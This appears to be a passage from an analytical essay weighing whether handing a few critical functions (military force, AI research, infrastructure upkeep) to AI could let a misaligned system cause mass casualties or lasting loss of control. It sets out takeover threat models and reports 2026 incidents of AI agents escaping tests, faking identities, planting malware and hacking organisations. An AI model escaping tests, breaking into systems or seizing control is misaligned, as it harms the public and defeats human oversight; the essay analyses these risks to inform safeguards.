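| Over a million deaths | Food and medicine deliveries across most of a large country | The government fails to organise rationing for many weeks |
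| Over a million deaths | Main and retail payments in several large countries | Governments fail to organise credit or rationing for a month or two |
| Lasting loss of control | Armed force, a means of improving AI, and upkeep of power and hardware | Nobody beyond the AI's reach removes it |

Handing a single function to AI could therefore be enough for a mass-casualty catastrophe. The nuclear set is by far the smallest, since it could consist of one AI in one headquarters, acting only as an adviser. Each of the other three sets contains dozens or thousands of institutions, so counting functions makes them look smaller than they are.

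The set for lasting control is a proposal, and one way to test it is to take away each part in turn.

Without control of armed force, the AI could still improve itself and keep its hardware running, but soldiers could enter its data centres and shut it down. It would survive only if people chose not to send them, perhaps because they could no longer imagine living without it. Broad delegation could therefore take the place of force by making people this dependent on the AI, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

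In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording hid the role of robot armies. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he expected people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because an AI could take control in easier ways than winning a war outright. Shulman replied that humanity isn't united in practice, so an AI could act earlier, but that it would eventually control the means of coercion either way. Even the best-known argument for breadth therefore ends with AI in control of one particular function, coercion.

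*Without a means of improving AI*, a system that controlled an army could keep power for a while, but its opponents could build better AI. If they started with AI 1 per cent as powerful and doubled its power every year, they would catch up in $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ years. The system could try to prevent this by closing every laboratory and chip plant within its reach, but that would not stop anyone in another country. So this part of the set should be widened to include any way of stopping everyone else from improving AI.

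*Without upkeep*, the AI would soon stop running. Its chips might last for years, but its data centres would run out of backup fuel within days of losing grid power. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI depends on would shut down if enough people died. But people could survive a lasting loss of control, and an AI with enough force might make them work.

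In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers in the German-occupied Netherlands went on strike at the request of their government in exile, and they stayed out until the liberation the following May. The Germans blocked food shipments in retaliation, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. Force did not get the strikers back to work, but the Germans brought in several thousand of their own railway staff to keep military trains running. In 2026, an AI would have very few robots that could replace striking workers.

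All three parts of the set therefore seem necessary, although something else can sometimes take their place. The proposal is least convincing in how small it looks, because upkeep alone includes power stations, mines, spare parts, transport and food for the workers. An AI could get all of that through broad automation or from people who obeyed it, but not from control of the grid alone. Deep delegation in three functions would be enough for lasting control only if the AI already had broad automation or people who obeyed it.

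The AI would not have to rule the whole world. Shulman imagined a future in which AI had taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI and robot army remained under human control. If a captured state had nuclear weapons, other countries might not dare to free it, as they have not dared to remove nuclear-armed human governments.

### Breaking in instead of waiting for access

So far, these sets assume that people hand the functions over. An AI might also break into them.

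Several AI agents broke into real systems in 2026. On 31 July, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations on their own. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that the UK's AI safety institute and OpenAI then revealed further cases on a single day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the British evaluation found unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

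Breaking into a website is much easier than controlling a power grid, but models have also become better at planning attacks on utilities. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced successful plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. Among models with downloadable weights, the strongest American one succeeded in 5.2 per cent of attempts and the strongest foreign one in 36.2 per cent.

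These tests measured planning only, and the models received information about their targets in advance. A plan can fail if the equipment differs from its description or if somebody notices the intruder. Frenos also did not name the models, so others can't easily check the results. But Frenos gave the models fairly simple tools, and better ones might have improved their scores. Even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment, because some of it reacts badly to unexpected commands.

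A break-in could give an AI the same access as delegation, but it would not make anyone dependent on the AI. When hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015, the crews still knew how to close the breakers by hand. Operators who discover an intruder want it out at once, but if they have relied on an AI for ten years, they may not be able to manage without it. A break-in is therefore a better substitute for delegation when the AI can do the harm quickly than when it has to stay in place for years.

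Undetected intruders can stay in a network for years. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. An AI that hid equally well could wait for a cold spell or a war before acting.

An AI with deep authority in one function could also break into others, so fewer functions might have to be delegated before misalignment could be catastrophic. Research agents at an AI company, for example, already have a lot of computing power and can write code, so they might not need anyone to give them access to the grid. But the grid would be much harder to restore if its staff had lost their manual skills by relying on a different AI. In that case, careful limits on permissions would offer less protection than regular practice at working without AI.

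### Which sectors experts consider most vulnerable

One survey gives some support to focusing on a few functions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

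Across most of the risks, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. One expert argued that these sectors are vulnerable because AI is deeply embedded in their critical decisions and failures have immediate, large-scale consequences. The experts rated agriculture and manufacturing fairly low, mostly 2 or 3 on a five-point scale.

The high rating for national security fits the comparison at the start of this section, but the other ratings fit it less well. Finance can suffer enormous losses without giving an AI much control over anything else. Food and chip production could matter a lot if AI ran them, but Saeri and colleagues attribute the low ratings for farming and manufacturing partly to how little AI those sectors use. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to AI risks in general, many of which, such as fraud and loss of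 privacy, have little to do with misalignment or delegation.

The survey defined catastrophe broadly, so its estimates of catastrophe need even more care. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI misalignment the figure was about 17 per cent, or 9 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count, and single hurricanes have cost more than that. Severe damage to democracy or privacy could count as well, so these figures are not estimates of the chance that AI will kill a million people.

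Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. About 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and they disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The survey also ended before the agents escaped from their tests in 2026.

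Over-reliance on AI, the risk closest to delegation, ranked twentieth in severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. This may be because over-reliance does little harm by itself but makes many other failures worse, an effect that rating the severity of each risk separately would miss.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute between breadth and depth depends on how many willing people an AI would need. Cotra guesses that keeping power stations, mines and chip plants running takes tens of millions of people today. If that were still true, an AI with an army would face the same problem the Germans had with the Dutch railways. If robots could do nearly all of that work, a small group of collaborators might be enough. Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient decades sooner than Lee does, so they would give very different answers about how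 dangerous deep delegation will be in the 2030s.

Another disputed question is whether soldiers will still be able to refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues count this ability among the main things that keep governments answerable to people, and drones could remove it while most of the economy still depended on human workers. In that case, people would lose their best means of correction long before delegation became broad. The number of soldiers a force needs to operate would be a better warning sign than the number of companies that use AI.

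The two sides also disagree about how fast AI research will advance. If progress stays gradual and several companies remain close together, people will have time to compare models and catch flaws, and an AI will probably become impossible to remove only if people depend on it for many functions. If one company's agents pull far ahead within months, a failure at that company might be enough to make an AI impossible to remove, though the resulting AI might be a superintelligence.

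Finally, people might see the danger and still not act. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI over an uncertain risk of extinction because people greatly value its benefits. Those benefits would also make any single delegation hard to reverse, even if the people in charge were still physically able to do it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how broad delegation has become by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. Measuring how deep it has become would require switching off the AI in a control centre or military headquarters for a day to see whether the staff could still do the work.
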